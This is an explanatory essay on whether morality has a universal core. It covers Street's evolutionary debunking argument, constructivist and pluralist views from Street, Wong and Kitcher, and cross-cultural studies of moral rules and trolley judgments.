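Street thinks it is more plausible for a realist to say there is a relation. On what she calls the tracking account, our ancestors did better because they could recognise what they had reason to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection may have favoured humans for responding to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks.

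Street's rival explanation is the "adaptive link" account. A reflex makes you pull your hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. Both link a circumstance to a useful response. She thinks value judgments do the same, but more flexibly. If you judge that someone's help is a reason to help them in return, you are more likely to return the favour and keep a useful partner.

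On the tracking account, people think they should care for their children because it is true, and recognising this truth was useful. On Street's adaptive link account, they think so because ancestors who made this judgment looked after their children, and so more of those children survived. Street's explanation needs only the judgment, the care it produced and the surviving children. The tracking account also needs an independent truth and an explanation of how recognising it helped.

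Whether knowing a truth helps an animal survive depends on the truth. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, so we have to mention the fire to explain why noticing it was useful. This is why Street's argument does not undermine our beliefs about fires and predators. But most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the ability would use energy. If moral truths are non-natural, as Moore thought, they cannot physically harm anyone, so it is unclear how noticing them would have helped anyone survive.

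Street also thinks that her account explains more than the realist's. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and many now think this is a mistake. A realist who agrees cannot say that the tendency evolved because it was correct. On Street's account it evolved, like parental care, because it directed help towards relatives and likely partners. Her account also explains why nobody thinks we have reason to scream at things because they are purple, since doing so would not have helped anyone.

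A realist could suggest that selection never favoured moral knowledge directly, and that this knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence, like our ability to do astrophysics. Street replies that grasping independent truths about value would take a specialised and sophisticated ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by accident. If it grew out of a simpler ability to grasp those truths, the realist still has to explain where that simpler ability came from.

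This reply assumes that moral knowledge needs a special faculty. A realist who thinks ordinary reasoning is enough will reject that assumption, although Street would again ask where the reasoning gets its first premises.

### When moral facts are natural facts

Sterelny and Fraser seem to have a good answer to Street. Facts about cooperation are much more like facts about fires than like Moore's non-natural goodness, because someone who cannot tell a reliable partner from a cheat will suffer for it, just as someone who fails to notice a fire will. Street accepts that natural selection could have enabled people to detect natural facts of this sort, but she asks how we know that these natural facts are the moral ones.

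To decide which natural facts are identical with moral facts, we have to use the moral judgments we already have. We accept a theory that identifies wrongness with damage to cooperation partly because it condemns betrayal and cruelty, which we already think are wrong. But if selection shaped those judgments, the dilemma returns. Either it is a coincidence that they pick out the right natural facts, or our ancestors had more children because they could tell which natural facts were identical with moral ones, which Street thinks is even less plausible.

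A naturalist could avoid this by saying that our own attitudes determine which natural facts count as moral. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind, on which "right" refers to the standard that humans actually have. Street argues that such views are not really realist, because creatures with other values could fix the meaning of their own word "good" in the same way. They and we would then be talking about different things, and neither would be mistaken.

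### The badness of pain

Pain may be the hardest case for an anti-realist. It seems bad for the person who feels it whatever anyone thinks, and evolution plainly enabled us to notice this. Street replies by asking what makes a sensation a pain. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why they have a reason to get rid of it, especially if another drug made them enjoy it.

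A realist might instead say that a sensation counts as pain only if the person feels an urge to stop it. Street argues that the pain is then bad partly because of the person's attitude to it, so its badness is not independent of attitudes.

This is less damaging to moral realism as defined here than to the broader realism that Street attacks. Moral facts can depend on states of mind, just as betrayal depends on trust. A realist can agree that a sensation is painful only if someone minds it, and still hold that inflicting such sensations for fun is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about doing so. But the second claim is about how people should treat one another, and Street would ask how we came to know it.

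## Intermediate views: a common core without stance-independent facts

Suppose your brother hits a cyclist with his car, leaves her badly injured and drives away. Only you know he was the driver, and she cannot get compensation unless you tell the police. Most people would agree that you owe something to each of them, but this doesn't settle what you should do.

Sharon Street, David Wong and Philip Kitcher take positions between error theory and realism. They accept that human beings share a good deal of morality, and that some moral claims are true or better justified than others. But they think the truth or justification of these claims depends on human attitudes and purposes, so they are anti-realists by the strict definition.

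### Street: reasons that follow from a person's own values

Street sketches a constructivist alternative to realism. On this view, what you have reason to do depends on what you would still value after testing all your value judgments against one another and revising them until they fit together. Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium. Street calls her view Humean constructivism because, unlike Kantian constructivists, she thinks the content of people's reasons comes from whatever they happen to value.

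People can still be wrong about their reasons. In Street's example, a man thinks he has a reason to treat people worse because they belong to another group. He is mistaken if he would give up that judgment in reflective equilibrium, even if he is sure of it now.

This view easily explains why our values often match what evolution would lead us to expect. Natural selection led our ancestors to see broken bones as bad. According to Street, broken bones really are bad for us, because that judgment holds up when we compare it with everything else we value. She thinks nothing was valuable before there were living things to value it.

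If Street is right, a shared psychology gives people widely shared reasons. Nearly everyone cares about their children and still would after any amount of reflection, so nearly everyone has reason to look after them. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, adds that shared history, as well as evolution, has shaped morality. People may therefore share reasons that don't come from any inborn principle.

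But nothing guarantees that everyone shares these reasons. Philosophers discuss an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people for fun and whose values are perfectly consistent. Street's view seems to imply that he has reason to torture people. The rest of us would still have good reason to stop him, but we could not correctly say that he had made a mistake.

Yudkowsky's example of a pill that makes you want to kill people shows how his view differs from Street's. If the pill added only that desire, killing would still conflict with the rest of your values, so both could say that you should not do it. But if the pill replaced all your values, Street would have to say that your reasons had changed too, while Yudkowsky would say that killing was still wrong by your original standard.

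A realist can also ask Street the question she asks naturalists. Facts about what a person values are natural facts too, so how does Street know that these are the ones that give people reasons?

In the case of the cyclist, Street would tell you to examine your own values. *constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010), a summary of another article by Street, describes three ways to deal with such a conflict. You may already have a view about how to weigh the two duties, perhaps without having put it into words. For example, you might keep quiet about a dented car but not about a badly injured person. If that doesn't help, you can ask which value is more fundamental, usually the one that affects more of your life. Family loyalty may influence where you live, how you spend your money and what you hope for. Finally, you may have to accept that there is no answer and choose without a reason, though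 Street suspects that many apparent dilemmas arise because people don't know enough.

Your sister might know the same facts, reflect just as carefully and conclude that she has to go to the police. If her values differ from yours, Street can say that neither of you has made a mistake.

### Wong: more than one adequate morality

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues that more than one morality is true or most justified, but that not every morality is. He began thinking about this because of his upbringing in a Chinese American home in the Midwest, where family duties weighed more heavily on him than on his friends. His mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, because the most important thing was to fulfil your responsibilities to others. He partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

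Wong thinks some moral disagreements persist because both sides accept the same values but rank them differently. He compares moralities that put relationships and community first with those that put individual rights and autonomy first, and he argues that neither kind is simply a mistake. He acknowledges that disagreement alone doesn't show that there are several right answers, since one side may be biased or short of evidence.

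Wong explains why some moralities are nevertheless inadequate by asking what morality is for. He thinks it has two functions. It makes cooperation possible, and it helps each person bring conflicting motives into order by offering ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. The two functions are connected, because people torn between their own motives make poor partners. But an ideal can include more than cooperation needs. Confucians, for instance, admire a person who performs a greeting or a mourning ritual gracefully, partly because the performance is beautiful.

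In a published comment on Curry and colleagues' article, Wong asks whether their seven cooperative rules leave room for such ideals or for the value of autonomy. Curry and colleagues reply that a fulfilling life involves more than cooperation, but that only the cooperative part is moral. This reply preserves their theory by classifying everything else as non-moral, but Wong's examples are meant to cast doubt on that classification.

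These functions, together with facts about human nature, rule out many possible moralities. According to a review of Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people are too self-interested to go on helping others for nothing, so any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. It must also support close relationships, such as those in families, because children need them to become adults who can set priorities and act on them. The reviewer points out that Mahayana Buddhists would question the first requirement, since they believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely.

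Wong thinks that, within these limits, the norms a group accepts determine which moral claims are true for its members. He thinks the limits leave a choice, for example when family and public justice conflict. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said that a son should do what is right rather than follow his father when the two conflict. In Greek tragedy, Antigone has to choose between her duty to bury her brother and the king's order to leave him unburied as a traitor.

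When values conflict, Curry and colleagues expect people to favour whichever side serves the larger form of cooperation, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how societies resolve these conflicts. Wong suspects that the concept of cooperation is too vague to show which form is best in given conditions. He also sees no reason to think that every serious conflict of values has a single correct solution.

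It may be true that you should protect your brother if your community ranks the two duties as Confucius did, and that you should report him if it ranks them as Xunzi did. But any adequate morality must recognise some special duties to relatives and leave it possible for strangers to trust each other.

But people often belong to more than one community. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families living in the United States, where most people give more weight to the individual. These families don't seem to be wrong just because they are outnumbered. Wong can answer that they also belong to the Confucian tradition, and that their values are correct by its norms. But then he needs to explain which norms apply to someone who belongs to both groups, as he did when he was growing up. If the answer depends on each person's mixture of loyalties, moral truth may differ from person to person, which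 the reviewer thinks Wong wants to avoid.

A universalist, who thinks there is a single true morality, can also accept much of the variety that Wong describes. One principle can require different things in different circumstances, or permit either of two choices. Wong replies that some moralities differ in their basic priorities as well as in the circumstances they apply to. This reply answers the universalist only if the single true morality does not itself permit groups to choose their own priorities.

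### Kitcher: ethics as a social technology

Kitcher thinks our ancestors began making ethical rules in response to the difficulties of living together. In a dialogue written by Mantzavinos, Kitcher calls this position pragmatic naturalism and tells a student that it does without "spooks", mysterious entities supposed to explain where ethics came from or how it improves.

Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, describes Kitcher's history in detail before criticising it. Chimpanzees sometimes help one another, but their groups are tense because one animal often disregards what another wants, which Kitcher calls an altruism failure. Humans reduced such failures by learning to obey commands, at first out of fear of punishment. A mother would order her children to share, and they would remember the order later. People then taught these commands to others, backed them with religion and came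 to follow them for reasons besides fear.

On this view, ethics is a social technology. Sterelny compares it to fire, which people first used for a few purposes and then for many more. Some of the new uses did terrible harm, but it would be absurd to give up fire. Kitcher likewise thinks we can defend ethics by showing that we could not live recognisably human lives without it.

According to the review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kitcher thinks ethics makes progress when it gets better at repairing altruism failures or at serving functions it acquired later. Roughly, a change is progressive if well-informed people with no special interest in the outcome would prefer to live under the new arrangements. Kitcher's examples include the abolition of slavery in the United States and the expansion of women's rights. He defines moral truths as the norms that would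 remain stable through an indefinite series of progressive changes, whereas realists usually think of progress as getting closer to the truth.

Sterelny agrees that philosophers should study the history of ethics but thinks this history counts against Kitcher. One way to vindicate a kind of thinking is to show that it tracks facts. For example, humans are much better than other apes at working out what others believe and want, and this skill has helped us only because it is accurate. Kitcher does not defend moral thinking this way, because he does not believe there is an external standard for it to track. He instead defends it by pointing to what moral norms have done for people.

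Sterelny therefore asks which people moral norms have helped. After the rise of farming, societies became much less equal, and ruling elites spent heavily on state religions that taught that the gods supported the elites' power. Sterelny thinks the norms people learned in such societies often helped rulers exploit them. He also doubts that commands made early cooperation possible, because commands require language, which people could have developed only if they were already cooperating. He gives more credit to sympathy and the trust that grows when people work together successfully.

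Better arguments may not be the reason norms improve. Sterelny points out that women won the vote early in Australasia, although people don't usually credit its societies with special moral insight. Slavery ended and women gained rights at times of great social and economic change. Kitcher's history would support ethics more strongly if he could show that these moral changes happened because they made people's lives better.

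The disagreement about tracking also affects how far we can trust our present moral views. People have often been confident of moral views that we now reject, so later generations may reject ours. Scientists face a similar worry about their theories, but they can answer that their methods for learning about the world have improved. Sterelny thinks it is harder for Kitcher to give this answer, because Kitcher rejects both moral expertise and any robust idea of moral facts. Sterelny and Fraser later suggested that moral thinking could track facts about cooperation, though they too accepted that the powerful had distorted moral thinking.

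Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the long-term progress that Kitcher's account requires is likely. If moral change never settled in any direction, few norms might remain stable, so there might be few moral truths in his sense.

Your brother's case is awkward for Kitcher because either choice involves an altruism failure, toward the cyclist if you keep quiet and toward your brother if you speak. The original function of ethics doesn't determine which failure is worse. Kitcher could ask which rule well-informed people would prefer to live under if they didn't know whether they would be the driver's relative or the victim. They might choose a rule that lets relatives refuse to give evidence but forbids them to destroy it. But people who value family life more than public justice might prefer a different rule, and Kitcher would then need a way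 to choose between these conflicting preferences.

### Where a realist would go further

In a hypothetical society, families always conceal their relatives' crimes. Injured strangers get nothing, but everyone, including the victims, approves of the custom and would still approve after careful reflection. Street would have to accept that people there have reason to conceal those crimes. Wong could object only if the custom prevented people from cooperating or living worthwhile lives, and Kitcher only if well-informed people would prefer to live without it. A realist could say that the custom wrongs its victims even if it passes all these tests.

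Realists can accept that some conflicts have no single right answer. Sterelny and Fraser allow for several near-optimal packages of norms, and perhaps some of these would require you to report your brother while others would not. This is close to Wong's position, since he also thinks it is a matter of fact whether a morality sustains cooperation. But Wong thinks a group's acceptance of a norm helps make it true for that group, whereas Sterelny and Fraser think a norm can be true for a group that has never accepted it.

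A non-naturalist might hold that the cyclist's claim outweighs your loyalty regardless of what anyone values or how well either rule works. This gives the cyclist a stronger complaint than Street, Wong or Kitcher can. But a realist who believes there is a stance-independent answer must still work out what it is. To do so, they would have to start from intuitions about brothers and strangers, and would then face Street's dilemma again.

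## Do all societies share moral rules?

If either argument for a universal core is right, people in very different societies should approve of much the same conduct. Curry and colleagues tested this by looking for a society that condemns any of their seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives or returning favours. In records from 60 societies, they found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable.

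This result leaves room for a lot of disagreement. People who all disapprove of theft may disagree about whom it is wrong to steal from, whether taking something by mistake counts as theft, and whether you should report a brother who steals.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

The records come from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how people in a society live. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Neighbours copy one another's customs, and two societies that share a rule because of copying are not independent evidence, so Curry and colleagues used a sample in which the societies are spread out. They accept that this reduces the problem but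 does not remove it.

They collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms, then searched for more with keywords. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the authors read them all and decided whether each showed people judging any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two thought relevant. In the end, 761 paragraphs contained at least one moral judgment.

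| Rule | Societies (of 60) | Favourable judgments | Initial agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others' property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 |
| Help your family | 47 | 214 | 0.52 |
| Help your group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 |
| Return favours and injuries | 43 | 151 | 0.66 |
| Respect superiors | 35 | 133 | 0.56 |
| Be brave | 32 | 101 | 0.65 |
| Divide disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0.14 |

The one unfavourable judgment comes from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia. According to an ethnographer, people there admired a person who stole openly, because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treat respect for property as good. Curry and colleagues think that in this case people valued a display of strength more than property.

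The rules were about equally common in all six regions. But the study included only about ten societies in each region, so it could have missed moderate differences.

Kappa measures how well readers agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Overall it was 0.58, which counts as moderate, but for fairness it was only 0.14. The readers actually gave the same answer about fairness for 1,241 of the 1,426 paragraphs, or 87%. But nearly all of these were paragraphs in which neither side saw anything about fairness, and readers who seldom find something will mostly agree by chance. Here chance alone would produce about 84.9% agreement, so

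kappa = (0.870 − 0.849)/(1 − 0.849) ≈ 0.14.

The kappa was low mainly because the third reader counted general praise of sharing as fairness, while the authors counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three readers then resolved every disagreement by discussion. They had disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a judgment, but never about whether a judgment was favourable. The low kappa therefore makes the number of societies with a fairness rule less certain, but it hardly affects the finding that 961 of 962 judgments were favourable.

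The instructions to the readers are a bigger problem for that finding. They counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. One of their examples of helping family was "being a loving mother", a phrase that already implies approval. They also defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who praised raids on their neighbours would not necessarily count against the rule. The prediction could still have failed, for instance if some society had condemned people who favour their relatives, but it was easier to confirm than the near-perfect score suggests.

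### Why a missing rule proves little

Curry and colleagues found a rule about dividing disputed resources in only nine of 60 societies. The other 51 may have had one that went unrecorded. Ethnographers were not looking for the study's seven rules, and they may not have asked about fairness or may have thought it too obvious to mention. The records contained an average of 4.4 of the seven rules per society, and only one each for the Somali and the Khasi of India.

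Societies with longer records tended to show more of the rules, with a correlation of 0.43, and the authors conclude that gaps in the records explain much of the variation. Squaring the correlation suggests a smaller role, with record length accounting for only about 18% of the differences between societies. Some of the rest may come from the categories themselves, because there are many ways to help a relative but few ways to divide something two people are fighting over.

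The study is therefore better evidence that no society in the sample condemns these behaviours than that every society has a rule in favour of them. Curry and colleagues call the seven rules "plausible candidates" for universals, but they also write that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". That is a little unfair to Locke, who made an exception for rules that hold society together, as most of the seven do.

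The study also could not show how societies rank the rules. The readers recorded only whether a judgment was present, so a rule that people would die for counted the same as one they mentioned in passing. They noticed 18 further passages in which two of the values conflicted, half of them involving family and group. The authors had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, and that some peoples felt bound to take revenge where others would keep the peace.

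### A word count of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to cover more of the archive, since reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow. They compiled lists of English words and phrases for each of the seven values and its opposite. "Clan" counts towards family, "IOU" towards reciprocity, "gallant" towards heroism and "carjack" towards offences against property. The program calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that came from each list. It processed 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

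The program detected most of the values in most societies. In the 196 new societies, its estimates ranged from 43% of them for fairness to 88% for group loyalty. The use of moral words differed only slightly between regions and between farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers.

These estimates are almost certainly too high. Alfano and colleagues checked the program against 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded, and it was right about 80% of the time. People had found family values in 138 of those paragraphs. The program caught 110 of them and wrongly flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. A program that never flagged family values would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. The program detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, whereas people had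 found it in 15%.

Alfano and colleagues reply that the program gave similar results for the old and new societies, so the true rates are probably similar too. This is reasonable if the program makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, but a measure this inaccurate could also hide real differences.

The method has a more serious limit as a test of shared morality, because it does not distinguish approval from disapproval. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. The larger survey therefore suggests that ethnographers write about these subjects almost everywhere, but the evidence that people approve of the behaviour still comes mainly from the original 60 societies.

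### Admired thieves and peaceful heroes

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent exceptions. An ethnographer reported that the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, "attach no value to fighting". They have no wrestling matches or duels, they regard proud or violent men as misfits, and their heroes are healers. Curry's theory predicts that people will admire both courage and displays of strength. The !Kung seem to think poorly of displays of strength, though they may still admire courage outside fighting, such as enduring pain or taking risks to help someone.

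The Navajo example shows how much the record depends on the ethnographer. One wrote that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and favour. Another wrote that they give help freely, with no duty to repay, and think of any later help as a new act of goodwill. The archive contains outsiders' interpretations of a people's morality, which may differ from the people's own account.

Most of the other exceptions involve theft. A writer on the Bedouin reported that stealing an enemy's cattle was something to be proud of. On the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, when boys stole vegetables from another village, their relatives laughed and took the theft as proof of bravery. Among Greek shepherds, even the victims admired an animal thief who got away with it.

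Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as courage outweighing respect for property. That fits the Greek shepherds, whose ethnographer added that the thief's bravery did not make the theft lawful. Similarly, people who enjoy films about bank robberies can admire the robbers without approving of robbery. But the Bedouin and Wogeo cases suggest a simpler explanation, that the rule against stealing protects some people's property much more than others'. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies disagreed about who could own what, and that in some, people could own other people.

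### Prinz on harm, sharing and incest

In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that any moral rule with definite content is universal. He begins with the rule against harming the innocent. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village, and the women cheered when he came home. Someone could reply that every society forbids harm unless there is an overriding reason for it. Prinz thinks this rule is empty unless we can list the reasons in advance, because the claim would still be true if we replaced "harm" with any other verb.

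This goes too far. People usually have to give a reason for hitting someone, but not for whistling. If this is true everywhere, people share a presumption against hitting, even if they accept different justifications. Prinz is right, though, that this presumption settles very little, since the Ilongot could have shared it and still cheered the boy.

Prinz's evidence on sharing comes from anthropologists who had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player receives some money and offers part of it to another. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. People in every society offered much more than 1%.

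These results suggest that people in all 15 societies expected some sharing but disagreed about how much. They are indirect evidence about fairness, because a player who makes a low offer may just be guessing that the other player will accept it. Prinz suggests that the Machiguenga have less use for equal sharing because they farm small family plots and rarely depend on people outside the family. This explanation is consistent with Curry and colleagues' prediction that societies care most about the kinds of cooperation they need.

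In a survey cited by Prinz, only 44% of cultures had a taboo against incest within the immediate family, though this taboo is often proposed as a universal one. The other 56% did not necessarily approve of such incest, since a society may not need a rule against something that hardly anyone wants to do. Attitudes to cousins vary more clearly. Many people in the West find sex between first cousins revolting, yet by one estimate a fifth of the world's couples are cousins.

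### Whether the rules are moral ones

Every society has norms, but some norms, such as table manners, are not moral. Curry and colleagues quote the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, who wrote in 2010 that we do not know whether moral norms exist in every culture. Machery and Mallon argued that researchers had not shown that people in many cultures have norms that are moral in any rich sense.

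The survey of 60 societies does not resolve this doubt, because its readers accepted words such as "duty", "shameful" and "taboo" as signs of a moral judgment. On Prinz's stricter test, people treat a rule as moral only if they would feel guilt or shame for breaking it themselves and anger or a similar emotion towards others who broke it. An ethnographer's remark that a people despise cowards is evidence of how they feel towards others, but it does not show whether they would feel guilt or shame at their own cowardice.

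People also draw the line between morality and custom in different places. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews studies that compared people in the United States with people in India and Brazil. The Indians and Brazilians saw many things as moral issues that the Americans considered matters of convention or personal choice, particularly those involving purity or group loyalty. In an experiment that Prinz describes, researchers told people about a man who masturbates with a dead chicken. American college students found this disgusting but not immoral, while poorer Brazilians condemned it.

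Such studies usually rely on written questions, which many people cannot read. *Unearthing the Foundations* instead used pictures to test Haidt's five moral foundations in three populations: Hadza hunter-gatherers, Datoga herders, and the Iraqw, who farm and herd. The answers did not consistently fall into the five groups Haidt's theory predicts. The Hadza and the Datoga reacted more strongly than Americans to violations of purity and less strongly to violations of care.

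The new picture test may partly explain the poor fit. But the findings raise problems for Curry's theory as well as Haidt's, because Curry does not count purity as a basic moral value, and the Hadza and Datoga seem to take it more seriously than Americans do.

Researchers can also avoid imposing their own list of moral rules by asking people for theirs. Purzycki and colleagues (2018), in *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior*, asked more than 600 people at eight field sites what makes a person good or bad. The participants included foragers, herders and people who bought everything they needed. Some themes were common to the sites and others were local. The participants also played a game in which they could secretly break the rules to favour someone. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more likely to follow the rules.

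What people call good may therefore be a weak guide to what they do, and their behaviour is no better at showing what they believe is right. In a global experiment reported in 2026, 69% of participants across 125 country samples cooperated. This shows that cooperation is common, but people can cooperate from habit or for their own advantage without thinking it is a duty.

### Accidents, excuses and punishment

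Suppose someone at a market picks up your bag, thinking it is theirs. Most people in Western countries would say this is much less bad than stealing it. Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told people in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities stories about harmful acts, and varied whether the person in the story had acted on purpose and whether they had some other excuse.

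In every society, people took intentions or circumstances into account to some degree, but how much they did so varied widely, and they accepted different excuses for different offences. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, people gave intentions particularly little weight. Two societies can therefore share a rule against taking other people's property and still disagree about whether the person at the market did anything seriously wrong.

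People may agree more about what should happen to offenders. *Why humans punish* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of two very different societies. People in both wanted offenders to replace what they had taken and to pay something extra, so that they would not do it again. Two societies are too few to establish that all societies share this view.

Societies disagree about who may punish. According to an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, people considered revenge by a victim's relatives legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and in 38 of those they considered it a duty. Curry's list puts revenge and returning favours under the same heading, "reciprocity", so a society that demands a revenge killing and one that forbids it could both count as approving of reciprocity.

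### Whose interests count

A rule against harming others depends on who counts as "others". *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which university students from 41 cultural groups sorted 30 people, animals and other things into four rings, according to how much moral concern they thought each deserved. The students generally put family and friends at the centre and murderers on the outside, but disagreed more about the middle. Foreign citizens and political opponents ranked above coral reefs and old forests in only 21 of the 41 groups.

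The general order was most similar in countries culturally close to the United States. University students in different countries also have more in common than farmers or herders from those countries would, so the study may overstate how much people agree.

Much of the disagreement is within countries. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* analysed answers from 42 student samples and from 86 nationally representative samples totalling about 640,000 people. At least 25% of the participants valued nature over human outsiders, and about 35% did the opposite. Country characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation.

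This is a problem for any survey that treats each society as having one morality. In a related question to Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that some utilitarians think family ties have no special moral weight and that some anarchists reject deference to superiors. They replied that such people are outliers, which is fair if a universal core only has to be common to nearly all societies. However, Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their archive cannot show how morals differ between rich and poor, or men and women, within a society, so we do not know how many outliers there are.

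People who disagree about whose interests count may still use similar criteria. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In each country, the moral standing people gave to something was most closely related to its perceived sentience, or capacity for feelings and sensations. Some disagreements about whose interests count could therefore come from different beliefs about what can feel. But such beliefs cannot explain why someone would rank a forest above a foreigner, unless that person believes the forest is more sentient.

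Social conditions may matter too. *Moral expansiveness around the world* compared 36 countries and suggests that the size of people's moral circles may depend on factors associated with how much they trust others in general. People may find it easier to care about strangers when they are less afraid of being cheated. People who care about strangers may also create societies where trust is safer.

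### Shared rules and different priorities

Suppose your brother steals a cow. Evidence from 60 societies suggests that people almost everywhere would consider theft bad and loyalty to a brother good. But they might disagree about whether it matters that the cow belonged to an enemy, or that he mistook it for his own. Even if they agreed he had done wrong, they might disagree about whether you should hide him.

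The last of these is a question of priorities. Eriksson's *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 90 societies. Much of the variation depended on whether a society prioritised concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, or concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty, authority and purity. Compared with 20 years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The survey covered everyday behaviour, so priorities about theft or killing may be more stable. Still, if a society's norms can change this much in 20 years, its present priorities are unlikely to be a fixed part of human nature.

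The evidence so far supports a core of shared presumptions that people should help their relatives, return favours, and not steal from their own group. It gives much less support to a shared set of complete rules, which would also specify whom each presumption protects, what excuses someone who breaks it, and which presumption takes priority when two conflict. An argument that needs only the presumptions, such as the first three steps of the argument from cooperation, is therefore fairly well supported, but settling your brother's case would require more than the shared core.

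The variation does not refute the argument from shared psychology, either. Its third premise is that people would agree on a core if they knew the same facts and reasoned well, and none of these studies tested this. The Machiguenga and the Americans who played the ultimatum game had grown up depending on different kinds of people, and the Bedouin who admired cattle raids had enemies who might raid them back. Hume would expect their verdicts to differ. To test the premise, researchers would have to give people from different societies the same information about a case, let them discuss it at length, and see whether their judgments moved closer together.

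## Is a moral core built into human brains?

Almost every society that ethnographers have described approves of helping relatives and returning favours. Prinz warns against inferring that a moral rule is innate because it is universal, using examples such as fire, clothes and weapons. Almost every society has these too, but nobody thinks people are born knowing how to make them. People everywhere face many of the same problems and have the same mental abilities, so they often arrive at the same solutions.

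The argument from shared psychology therefore needs evidence that evolution fixed part of the content of moral judgment. According to Prinz, researchers would have to find moral rules that everyone shares, exclude other explanations for them, and show that the mental mechanisms behind them are specific to morality. The last requirement matters because people can use an innate ability for something it did not evolve to do. People are born able to sort speech sounds into categories, but chinchillas can do it too, so the ability probably did not evolve for language.

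Prinz also points out that innate traits can be flexible. When the male that leads a group of blue-headed wrasse dies, the largest female turns into a male. The fish has two built-in settings, like a parameter in Chomsky's grammar. A starling is born able to learn songs, but the range of songs it can learn is open-ended. If human morality is like the starling's song, people are born ready to learn moral rules but without any particular ones, so this innate capacity would not give everyone the same moral core.

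### Runaway trolleys

The best-known evidence for built-in moral principles comes from trolley cases. In the common version of the switch case, pulling a lever saves five people by diverting a trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one man. In the version used by Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, a railway worker can divert an empty boxcar from five repairmen onto an empty sidetrack, but the moving switch will crush another repairman. In the footbridge case, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley judgments in Nicaragua, reports that about four-fifths of participants in earlier research approved of pulling the lever, but only about half approved of pushing the man.

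The footbridge case differs from the switch case in at least two ways: the bystander uses the man's body as a means to stop the trolley, and has to push him. A third case, the loop, helps to separate these two factors. The sidetrack curves back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless it hits the one man and stops. A bystander who pulls the lever uses him as a means without touching him.

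Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to these three cases in ten languages. Everywhere, people approved of the sacrifice most in the switch case, less in the loop case and least in the footbridge case. Overall approval in the loop case was closer to that in the switch case than to that in the footbridge case, which suggests that people object somewhat to using a man as a means, as Mikhail's theory predicts, and much more to pushing him.

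In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues reported a similar test in 45 countries. In Western, Eastern and Southern countries, people were less willing to approve of a sacrifice if the agent had to use physical force on the victim. In Western countries, force mattered more when the agent also intended the harm as a means, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere. The evidence for universality is therefore stronger for the aversion to pushing than for the subtler principle that interests defenders of moral grammar.

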